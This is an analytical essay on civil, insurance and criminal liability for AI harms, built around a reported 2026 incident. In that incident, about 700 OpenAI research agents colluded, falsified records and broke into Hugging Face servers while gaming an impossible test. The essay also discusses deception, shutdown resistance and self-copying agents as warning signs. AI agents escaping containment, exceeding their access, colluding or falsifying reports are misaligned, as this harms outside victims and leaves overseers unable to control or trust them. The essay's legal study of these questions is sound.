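Weil wants experts to help juries estimate *N*. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate whether the model could take it and, if so, how likely it was to do so. Adding up the expected harm from these routes would give a minimum, because there might be others nobody had considered. Evaluators could also look for general warning signs, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and collusion with other AI systems.

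The estimate would have to reflect what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the model. Evaluators could use the accident to decide which routes to study, but not to raise their estimate of the risk. Juries would find this difficult, because an accident looks more likely once it has happened.

Small disagreements between experts about the probability of very rare events would also produce huge differences in damages. If one witness put the chance of catastrophe in the first example at one in a million and another put it at one in 10,000, the award would be $1 billion on the first estimate and $100 billion on the second. Serious experts could easily differ by that much. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let the jury choose one within a reasonable range, but a figure chosen from such a wide range would be hard to defend on appeal.

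Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that it might be difficult to find smaller harms that reliably correlate with uninsurable risks. He proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers a fee based on their risk, and return the money to the industry to fund research into reducing that risk. This approach does not depend on a near miss or on punitive damages, but someone still has to estimate the probability of an uninsurable harm.

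### The incentive to hide near misses

If a $50 million injury could lead to a further $1 billion in damages, a developer would gain a lot by keeping anyone from finding out what its system had done. It could settle quickly in return for silence, or avoid investigating why the system misbehaved. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of risk already exposes companies to punitive damages, and that strict liability would not remove this problem.

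An economic model in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) supports this concern. In the model, a company can spend money investigating the possible harms of a new product, but doing so reduces its chances of success. If the regulator would allow the product when nobody knows about the harm, discovering the harm leads only to a fine, so the company does not investigate. The model concerns regulators' fines and products that are hard to modify, but the reasoning also applies to damages. One solution in the paper is to let the regulator ban a product without proof of harm, which gives the company a reason to find out how harmful the product is.

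A developer could also train its models to avoid visible mistakes without making the models much safer. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that liability could encourage this. In response, he proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe.

His basic calculation offers some protection as well, because the award rises as near misses become rarer. In the first example, if the developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.1% and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $10 million. But at 0.01% the award would be $100 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion could pay only half of it. Its expected payment would fall to $5 million, so it would save money by hiding the problem.

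### A model of liability for AI products

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study a similar idea for partly autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. They assume that either the AI or its user can make a mistake that harms third parties, and that the AI also creates a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Under these assumptions, setting AI liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can discourage companies from making their products too autonomous. Society can benefit even if companies do less research as a result.

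Suppose greater autonomy causes $100 million in harm from ordinary accidents, which the manufacturer can pay for, and $40 million in expected harm from extreme events, which it cannot. If the manufacturer pays only for the ordinary accidents, it ignores the other $40 million. Charging it $1.40 for every dollar of ordinary harm makes it pay the full $140 million.

The rule works less well for research. A manufacturer saves money by making a safety improvement that reduces both ordinary accidents and extreme risk. But if an improvement cuts only the expected extreme harm, say from $40 million to $10 million, the manufacturer still pays $140 million and gains nothing. In the *Economic Journal* version of their paper, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot achieve full efficiency here and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can work better. Hua (2024), presenting the paper in Singapore,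 added that the best level of liability differs for an AI and a human user even when they cause identical losses.

Weil's formula would reward such an improvement, because *N* would fall, but only if the court could measure the change. A regulator that could inspect the model before an accident would probably be better able to do so.

### What compulsory insurance would add

Developers will not buy enough insurance voluntarily. If a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, insuring against all of it would cost at least $100 million on average. Without insurance, the developer's expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. Most of the policy's benefit would go to the victims, so the law has to require developers to buy insurance.

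Compulsory insurance would make more money available after an accident, and it could also change behaviour beforehand. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that the companies that take the lead in AI may be the ones that most underestimate its risks. An annual premium would make even an overconfident company pay for the risk its insurer sees. Weil wants regulators to base the required cover on the greatest harm a system would be likely to cause. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil described requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

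Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout doubts that ordinary pricing and monitoring would fully correct this, but expects insurers to do more when the risk is catastrophic. They would have to pool their money to offer coverage, so they would not compete with one another and could share the cost of safety research and inspections.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends barring pure captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure, to prevent developers from meeting an insurance requirement on paper only. It favours a mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by several developers.

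Compulsory insurance would not automatically pay the punitive damages that Weil proposes. California, among other states, does not let companies insure against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. That reason would not apply if the damages were a charge for risk rather than a punishment, but the legislature would still have to change the rule.

### The nuclear precedent

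The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so the government promised up to $500 million more. The private share has since grown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cover | Private insurers | $500 million |
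| Shared cover | The nuclear industry collectively | $13 billion |
| Anything above that | The government | Not fixed in advance |

Plant operators contribute to the shared layer after an accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, it once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the company's board and the regulator that the two had ignored warnings.

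A similar arrangement for AI would have far fewer members. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so $13 billion comes to about $140 million per reactor. Five AI developers sharing the same amount would owe $2.6 billion each. Even then, the two private layers would cover 1.35% of a $1 trillion loss.

Trout proposes strict but capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, which would simplify lawsuits and prevent several insurers from covering the same loss. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, but suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would add little. He reasons that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a high cap with compulsory insurance would make developers pay more than they do now.

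Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that capping liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Regulators can also make up for limited nuclear liability with safety rules, because engineers know how to run nuclear plants safely, but nobody has comparable rules for frontier AI. He has the better argument about extinction, which no insurance policy can cover. But Trout's system would probably do more to deter a developer worth $50 billion from risking a $300 billion disaster than uncapped liability without insurance would.

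The two sides also disagree about what happened to nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the Act with giving companies the confidence to invest, while Weil says that capped liability and detailed regulation together almost entirely stifled the industry. Both accounts could be partly true, because American companies built many reactors after 1957 and regulation became stricter in the 1970s.

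*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that government support can leave developers with the profits and the public with the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies that a government that agrees in advance to cover extreme losses can demand premiums, security measures and transparency in return. It adds that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net profit. A government that makes no such agreement may still have to pay after a disaster, when it is too late to impose conditions.

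### Whether insurers can price loss of control

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Losses should be random, insurers should be able to estimate them, the largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be affordable. Loss of control does poorly on most of these criteria. Insurers have few past accidents to study, and developers know far more than insurers about their models. Thousands of customers may also use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

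A risk can be insurable even without a record of past accidents. Nuclear insurers study how an accident could develop, step by step, and send engineers to inspect plants. Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. This would be harder for them because a reactor's failures follow known physics, while an AI agent may escape human control in a way its developer has not imagined.

Many insurers are moving in the opposite direction. In 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Other policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a warning that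 this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, fears that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Companies now use AI for so many ordinary tasks that it may be hard to say which losses arise from it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects legal disputes over the new wording.

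The exclusions affect deployers as well as developers. If the accounting firm's policy excludes AI, the firm may have to use its own funds to compensate its client for the deleted records, and a small firm could itself be judgment-proof.

Compulsory insurance could amount to a ban if, for example, the law required frontier developers to carry $10 billion of cover and nobody would sell it. Some supporters of liability might welcome that, since insurers' refusal would suggest that the risk was too great, but insurers also refuse risks that are merely unfamiliar, as they did with much of the nuclear risk in 1957. To avoid a ban, a legislature would have to start with a smaller requirement or provide public cover while the market developed.

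Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for businesses could harm the people it is supposed to help by making insurance against injury much more expensive. This matters most for customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, and less for outsiders like Hugging Face, which would gain protection without having to buy the product.

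### Whether the July 2026 attack was a near miss

Several features of the attack on Hugging Face match Weil's warning signs. About 700 agents worked together without OpenAI's knowledge, and some falsified records. However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no public evidence that they resisted being switched off. The attack shows that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have pursued a catastrophic goal.

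The precautions OpenAI could have taken also differ in how much they would reduce catastrophic risk. Better monitoring of hacking tests might have stopped this attack and would help contain a more dangerous model. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented the attack too, but would do little about catastrophic risk. A jury applying Weil's formula would have to decide which of these precautions mattered more.

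Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, the expected uncollectable harm from the experiment was $10 million, and, given the warnings in May and June, an escape that injured an outsider was 50% likely. The punitive award would be $20 million, or four times the compensation, which is within the Supreme Court's usual range. If the escape had been only 1% likely, the award would be $1 billion. Jurors might find it strange that OpenAI would pay less because an escape was more likely, but this is because the same charge is spread over more frequent accidents.

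Under existing California law, Hugging Face would probably struggle to obtain punitive damages. It would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, but an officer, director or managing agent of the defendant company must have been involved. OpenAI's account of the warnings points to on-call staff rather than senior leaders.

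Weil's rule would give a victim a much stronger reason to go to court, because in the first illustration Hugging Face could win $25 million instead of $5 million. It would also give OpenAI a reason to offer a private settlement before a jury could estimate the risk.

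## Criminal liability of companies for what their AI systems do

A court can award punitive damages only if the victim sues, and Hugging Face chose not to. A public prosecutor can bring a criminal case without the victim's agreement. However, in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former policy adviser in Australia, argues that no existing offence clearly covers the July 2026 attack, although a person who did what the agents did would have committed several. Slabe wants legislatures to create a new offence.

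### Why the attack may not have been a crime

The obstacle to convicting a company for what its AI system does is that most crimes require a guilty state of mind. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the offender to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent cannot commit either offence because it is not a legal person. An OpenAI employee could have committed one by sending the agents to Hugging Face, but there is no public evidence that anybody sent them there.

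An engineer who carelessly builds a weak sandbox has not intentionally entered anyone's computer. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on "wilful blindness", which American courts treat as knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. That would fit a manager who suspected that agents were inside another company's servers and told staff not to look. The known facts support this argument less well, because the alert that staff dismissed in June concerned OpenAI's own network.

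Prosecutors can still charge some crimes that involve AI. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Mihailis Diamantis, 2021) describes poster sellers on Amazon who agreed to fix prices and programmed their pricing algorithms to do it. American prosecutors could charge them under ordinary competition law because people had planned the scheme. Prosecuting a company is harder when nobody chose what its system did. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

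### How a company acquires a guilty mind

Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), American federal courts treat an employee's acts and thoughts as the company's if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. Diamantis notes that the rule applies even if the employee was disobeying orders or the company did not benefit.

Some courts also add together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court reasoned that if three employees each know one part of a reporting requirement, the bank knows all of it. Under this approach, OpenAI as a company may have known a good deal about escaping agents by early July. But combined knowledge of warnings does not amount to an intention to break into Hugging Face.

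English law is narrower. Prosecutors traditionally had to prove that the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director, had a guilty mind, and directors of large companies seldom commit the offence themselves. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed this on 29 June, twelve days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. A company is now guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority" (quoted by the law firm Watson Farley & Williams). Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, whatever their title. According to Osborne Clarke (2026), having compliance procedures is no defence.

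The new rule extends a 2023 rule that covered only economic crimes. Prosecutors had not used that earlier rule in any publicised case by February 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026).

If OpenAI's on-call staff had knowingly helped the agents attack Hugging Face, the American rule could have made the company guilty. The English rule probably could not have, because on-call staff are unlikely to be senior managers. Neither rule makes a company guilty of what its AI system does when no person has done anything wrong.

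Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have committed the act, and "agent" means someone who can act for the company in law.

### Treating the system's acts as the company's

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues for extending the American rule to software, so that a company would answer for some algorithms just as it does for employees. Otherwise, he warned in a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs, companies have a reason to automate work before the technology is safe. For example, a security firm might face prosecution if its human testers broke into a stranger's servers, but without such a rule it could avoid that risk by giving the work to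 AI agents.

His test requires the company to have substantial control over the system and to claim substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring, modifying, overriding and shutting down the system. A business that uses someone else's search engine benefits from it but doesn't control it. A social media company controls its platform but may gain nothing from a user's crime there. Uber would have met both requirements in the Herzberg case, so the law would have treated the car's driving as Uber's.

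The prosecutor would still have to prove the company's state of mind. Diamantis would infer it from patterns of conduct. In another article, *Corporate Criminal Minds*, he proposes that jurors consider the company as a whole and infer its state of mind from its actions and the circumstances, as they do with a human defendant. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide.

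OpenAI would probably meet the control and benefit test for the July attack. It trained the research model, could switch it off and was using it to learn about its models' abilities. The agents' conduct also looked purposeful, since about 700 of them spent days breaking into the same company. OpenAI held transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so a court that counted stored information as knowledge might find that the company knew about the attack while it was happening, even if no employee had read them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that could make such findings less arbitrary.

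Diamantis's test has a weakness that is particularly serious for systems that resist control. Suppose an agent copies itself onto computers around the world and its developer can no longer monitor, change or stop it. The developer would no longer show most of the signs of control, just as its system became most dangerous. Diamantis accepts that his test would be little help with an algorithm that operates under nobody's control and for nobody's benefit. A court could avoid this result by asking who controlled the system when it began to run.

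The proposal could also misdescribe what the company did wrong. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post making a similar suggestion, accepts that a dog's owner should pay for a bite but finds it absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Convicting OpenAI of intentional hacking would raise the same problem, because if its staff did anything wrong, it was failing to prevent the hacking.

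Slabe calls Diamantis's idea elegant but objects that *respondeat superior* ignores the quality of a company's precautions. The objection is only partly fair, because Diamantis uses control and benefit to decide whether the company acted and treats fault as a separate question. Slabe's doubt about proof is more convincing. A prosecutor would need to establish a pattern, perhaps from thousands of transcripts, and OpenAI could reply that 700 agents running on closely related models in one test amount to a single episode.

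### A failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe would instead make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI system from causing harm. The United Kingdom has three failure-to-prevent offences, which cover bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion, and fraud (Chambers, *Anti-Corruption 2026*, 2026). Slabe bases the proposal on the newest, failure to prevent fraud, which has been in force since September 2025.

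Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

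Section 199 requires a person who commits fraud, so it could not apply to an AI agent acting alone. Slabe removes that requirement and starts with the harm.

| | Failure to prevent fraud | Slabe's proposed offence |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | An associated person commits fraud | An AI system's conduct causes harm above a threshold |
| Whose intention matters | The associated person's | Nobody's |
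| Who can be guilty | A large organisation | A company that developed and deployed the system |
| Defence | Reasonable procedures, or good reason to have none | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |
| Who must prove the defence | The company | The company |

Deployment would include internal use, so OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it never released the research model. The accounting firm in the earlier example would not be guilty, because it deployed the office agent but did not develop it. The offence would also cover some misuse, because the company's precautions must address the risk that its system will materially assist or encourage harm.

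The offence is broader than the gap it is meant to fill, because it could cover mistakes that would not normally be criminal if a human made them. For example, a developer might be guilty if its AI adviser gave honest but mistaken investment advice that cost users millions and the losses exceeded the threshold. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the offence to particular kinds of harm, such as death, serious injury and unauthorised access to computers.

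Slabe points to similar ideas in American law. The Supreme Court has upheld the convictions of senior officers who neither took part in a violation nor knew of it, and Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure. But prosecutors must prove that the bank's failure was wilful, whereas the offence Slabe proposes would not require proof of a guilty state of mind.

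### What a trial over the July attack would decide

The US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws, so a new American offence could apply only to later incidents. If it had been in force in July, prosecutors could have proved most of their case from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI developed the research model, used it internally and accepts that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Slabe gives no figure for the harm threshold, so it is unclear whether the attack would meet it. A minimum as high as the ARCH Act's would exclude the attack. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some hacking a more serious offence if it causes $5,000 of loss in a year, and investigating an intrusion into 41 servers would almost certainly cost more than that.

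The rest of the trial would be about OpenAI's precautions. Under section 199, a court considers the procedures a company had when the fraud happened, so under the same approach the improvements OpenAI made after discovering the attack would not count. Jurors would need to know what reasons staff gave on 27 June for letting the run continue, who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether the team that noticed the message board in May had told anyone with the power to stop the test.

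Otherwise, the two sides would make much the same arguments about care as in a negligence case. On the public facts, OpenAI would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable, unless unpublished records show that it took much more care in deciding to restart than its August report describes.

Slabe's offence would also be easier to prove than negligence because it requires a link between the AI system and the harm, but not between the missing precaution and the harm. Hugging Face would have to show in a negligence claim that better care would have prevented its losses. A developer with poor safeguards could be guilty of the offence even if good ones would have failed too. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to punish poor safeguards, but the fine should take into account that good ones would not have prevented the harm.

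### Reversing the burden of proof

Suppose jurors think there is a 45% chance that a developer's precautions were reasonable. Under Slabe's offence they would have to convict, because the developer must show that its precautions were more likely reasonable than not. They would have to acquit if the prosecution instead had to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt.

Slabe describes the offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and argues that the company should bear the burden because it has the evidence. This argument is stronger for private claimants than for prosecutors, because an American grand jury can demand a company's records before any charge, and companies have no constitutional privilege against incriminating themselves. Prosecutors do lack the expertise to interpret the records, and OpenAI's engineers could explain a sandbox far more easily than a prosecutor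 could.

American constitutional law probably allows a legislature to make the company prove its defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a defendant to prove a defence, as long as the prosecution proved every element of the crime. A critic could still object that carelessness is the only blameworthy part of this offence, so the prosecution should have to prove it. That objection would be much stronger if individuals could go to prison, but section 199 allows only a fine, and a legislature copying it could do the same.

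Slabe rejects the harsher alternative of convicting a developer no matter how careful it was. He thinks strict liability can suit civil claims, but convicting a company that was ready to prove it had taken care would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

### What counts as reasonable precautions

A criminal law should let people know in advance what it prohibits. The British government must publish guidance on procedures for preventing fraud, but the Home Office describes its *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* guidance as advisory, and a company that follows it can still be convicted. The law firm CMS reports that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, tries to "get behind the pronouncements" to find out how a company's policies work in practice.

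Companies have had centuries to learn how employees commit fraud but very little time to learn how AI agents escape human control. Slabe's assurance that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about" therefore seems too confident, particularly when the developer is running an experiment nobody has tried before. Juries in negligence cases get no more guidance on what counts as reasonable care, but a company found negligent only has to pay damages and does not face a criminal conviction.

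A legislature could make the offence fairer by requiring a public body to publish guidance and update it often. The guidance could start with basic precautions, such as monitoring hacking tests while they run. Developers could use their compliance as good evidence in their defence, and would have little basis for arguing that the law was vague if they had ignored the guidance.

### How often British prosecutors have used these offences

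British prosecutors have most often used the bribery offence, which has been in force since 2011, but it has seldom led to a contested trial. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment contractor, was the first company to argue at trial that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. According to Comsure's *The first contested “failure to prevent” case*, Skansen had itself reported that its former managing director paid a £10,000 bribe to win a £6 million contract. A jury convicted it in 2018. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

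Larger companies have generally admitted the offence of failing to prevent bribery or settled. The oil services company Petrofac pleaded guilty to seven counts in 2021 (Mondaq, *What is to come from the SFO in 2026*). Three more companies were sentenced after convictions in April 2022, in a case that Marion, in *Falling flat*, says went largely unnoticed.

The Serious Fraud Office's prosecution of United Insurance Brokers would be the first of its own failure-to-prevent cases to go before a jury, according to its *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. The alleged bribes ended in March 2016. The trial is due in June 2027, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*, and an AI developer could replace its models many times in those eleven years.

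The other two offences have led to less enforcement. Tax authorities brought the first charge for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion in 2025, eight years after that offence took effect. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case under the fraud offence in its first year. The firm considers this unsurprising because large fraud investigations take years. It also expects that prosecutors will often find it easier to rely on the senior manager rule, since they would not have to prove an intention to benefit the company. That rule would not help when an AI agent acts and no manager is guilty, so prosecutors might have more reason to use an AI offence than the fraud offence.

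Slabe accepts that convictions would be rare and says the aim is to change how the industry behaves. Rare prosecutions can do that only if the penalties are large. A 2% chance of a $500 million fine gives a developer an expected cost of $10 million, which is too little to justify spending $20 million on better containment. Fear of a public trial might also deter developers, but the British record offers little evidence of how much.

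### What a conviction adds to civil penalties

Criminal fines can be far larger than the civil penalties California could plausibly collect over the July attack. Chambers lists a £280 million fine for the commodities company Glencore in 2022 and a £585 million penalty for the gambling company Entain in 2023. The British share of Airbus's 2020 settlement was £991 million. But these were bribery cases involving valuable contracts, and a court might set a much smaller fine for an attack that earned the developer nothing. A legislature could also raise the civil penalties.

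Slabe argues that a conviction publicly condemns what the company did, while damages only move money from one party to another. A criminal court could also order a developer to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme, though civil courts and regulators can impose similar restrictions. When TD Bank pleaded guilty, the limit on the growth of its American business came from a banking regulator. California's civil suit already seeks an order that could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

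A conviction therefore mainly adds condemnation, along with the consequences of a criminal record. Clifford Chance notes that a conviction can affect a company's ability to win public contracts, which could matter to a developer that sells to governments.

Large companies often avoid both consequences through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges if the company pays a penalty and meets other conditions. Airbus and Entain both made such agreements, and British law also allows them for failure to prevent fraud. If an AI offence worked the same way, OpenAI might pay a large sum and accept outside monitoring without a jury examining its safeguards. The public trial that Slabe hopes for would probably happen only if the company thought it could win or prosecutors refused to settle.

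Shareholders, including those who had no influence over the test, would bear most of the cost of either a fine or a settlement. Corporate cases rarely lead to the conviction of the people involved. Mondaq reports that in the twelve years British prosecutors have been able to make these agreements, the Serious Fraud Office has convicted only one individual after a company admitted wrongdoing in a related agreement.

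## Personal liability of executives and directors

When an AI company pays damages or a fine, the executive who approved a dangerous experiment may lose nothing. In a 1993 article, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that the law may need to punish individuals even when the company pays for the harm, because a company can do little worse to its employees than dismiss them. Suppose an executive will receive a $20 million bonus for launching a model before a rival does, and the launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster would end a career worth another $50 million, the executive's expected loss is only $500,000.

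### Why liability usually stops at the company

A company normally answers for its own debts. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, and its directors and officers usually owe nothing. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, usually because the owners treated the company's money as their own. Courts are unlikely to do this with a frontier developer that has thousands of employees and proper accounts. To hold an executive liable, a claimant or prosecutor therefore has to show that the executive personally did something wrong, or find a rule that makes executives liable because of their position.

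People who commit a tort are liable for it even if they were doing their job. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman had installed lights outside her home after a burglary. The directors of her housing association ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally. Under its test, directors can be liable if they knew or should have known that a hazard under their control could injure someone, and a prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

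The same court had ruled in 1970 that officers do not normally owe damages to outsiders for carelessness that causes only financial loss. Hugging Face would therefore have more trouble suing an OpenAI executive than suing OpenAI, unless a court treated the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers as property damage.

**Criminal negligence.** An executive whose extreme carelessness kills someone can be guilty of manslaughter. Four English teenagers died on a canoeing trip in 1993. Instructors had earlier warned Peter Kite, the managing director of the company that ran the activity centre, in writing about its safety. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he went to prison. Kite ran a small company and had read the warning. In a large AI company, a similar warning might pass through several managers and never reach the chief executive.

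Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict officers who had the power to prevent a violation, even if they did not know about it. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case about a Buffalo company that had shipped substandard and mislabelled drugs. The jury convicted the company's president, Joseph Dotterweich, but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that officers, unlike the public, could find out about such dangers.

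In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park, and found rodents there again a few months later. Park said he had left the problem to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent the violation would have a defence. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

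The responsible corporate officer doctrine determines who can be guilty of an offence, but a statute must first create the offence. Dotterweich and Park were convicted of violating the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. No comparable federal statute makes it a crime to let an AI system escape control, and California's SB 53 provides only civil penalties.

Directors also owe their company a duty of oversight, which requires them to watch for serious risks. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or if they consciously ignore its warnings (*In re Caremark*, 1996). In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring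 food safety. A Delaware judge confirmed in 2023 that officers have a similar duty. However, carelessness is not enough to breach either duty, and any damages go to the company, not to the people harmed.

### Indemnities and insurance

An executive who loses a lawsuit may not have to pay personally. Delaware law lets a company reimburse its directors and officers for damages, fines and legal costs in cases brought by outsiders, if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful.

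A company cannot reimburse its directors for damages they owe to the company itself, but it can buy insurance to cover those damages. In 2021, Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of claims that they had failed to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, and their insurers paid it.

An executive sued for ordinary negligence may pay nothing personally because the developer bears the cost. But insurers in California cannot cover a person's wilful wrongs, and executives must serve any prison sentence themselves. Legislatures and regulators can impose further limits. British financial regulators prohibit firms from paying or insuring against the regulators' fines on managers, and New South Wales prohibits insurance against fines for workplace safety offences.

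### Florida's lawsuit against Sam Altman

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Altman on 1 June 2026. The lawsuit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and to people whom some users attacked, not loss of control. His office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, helped gunmen plan shootings and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe.

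Florida brings ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. All except fraudulent misrepresentation are brought against Altman. The counts for defective design and failure to warn look like the weakest against him personally, because product liability normally falls on the business that makes or sells a product.

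Florida's case against Altman depends on showing that he took part. The state says he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT and chose which features went into production. According to GDN Online, Uthmeier said Altman had been "very central" to pushing some of them. The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The state says OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida also alleges that in 2023 he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers considered a safety review of another model unnecessary. The general counsel, when asked about this, said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

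If Florida can prove the allegation about GPT-4o, it will have a strong argument that Altman participated. But the state took much of its account of his conduct from press reports, including a *New Yorker* article, and will need documents or witnesses to prove that account.

Florida is asking for permanent court orders against the alleged practices, damages (including punitive damages), and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the trade practices law. A violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida can obtain penalties without proving what Altman knew. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though a judge would be very unlikely to impose that.

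The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures. Altman, who lives in California, might also argue that Florida's courts lack jurisdiction over him. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court accepted that argument from the head of the company behind 7-Eleven, whose only relevant link to the state was his work for the company. Florida appears to have anticipated this defence, because its complaint alleges that Altman personally participated and benefited.

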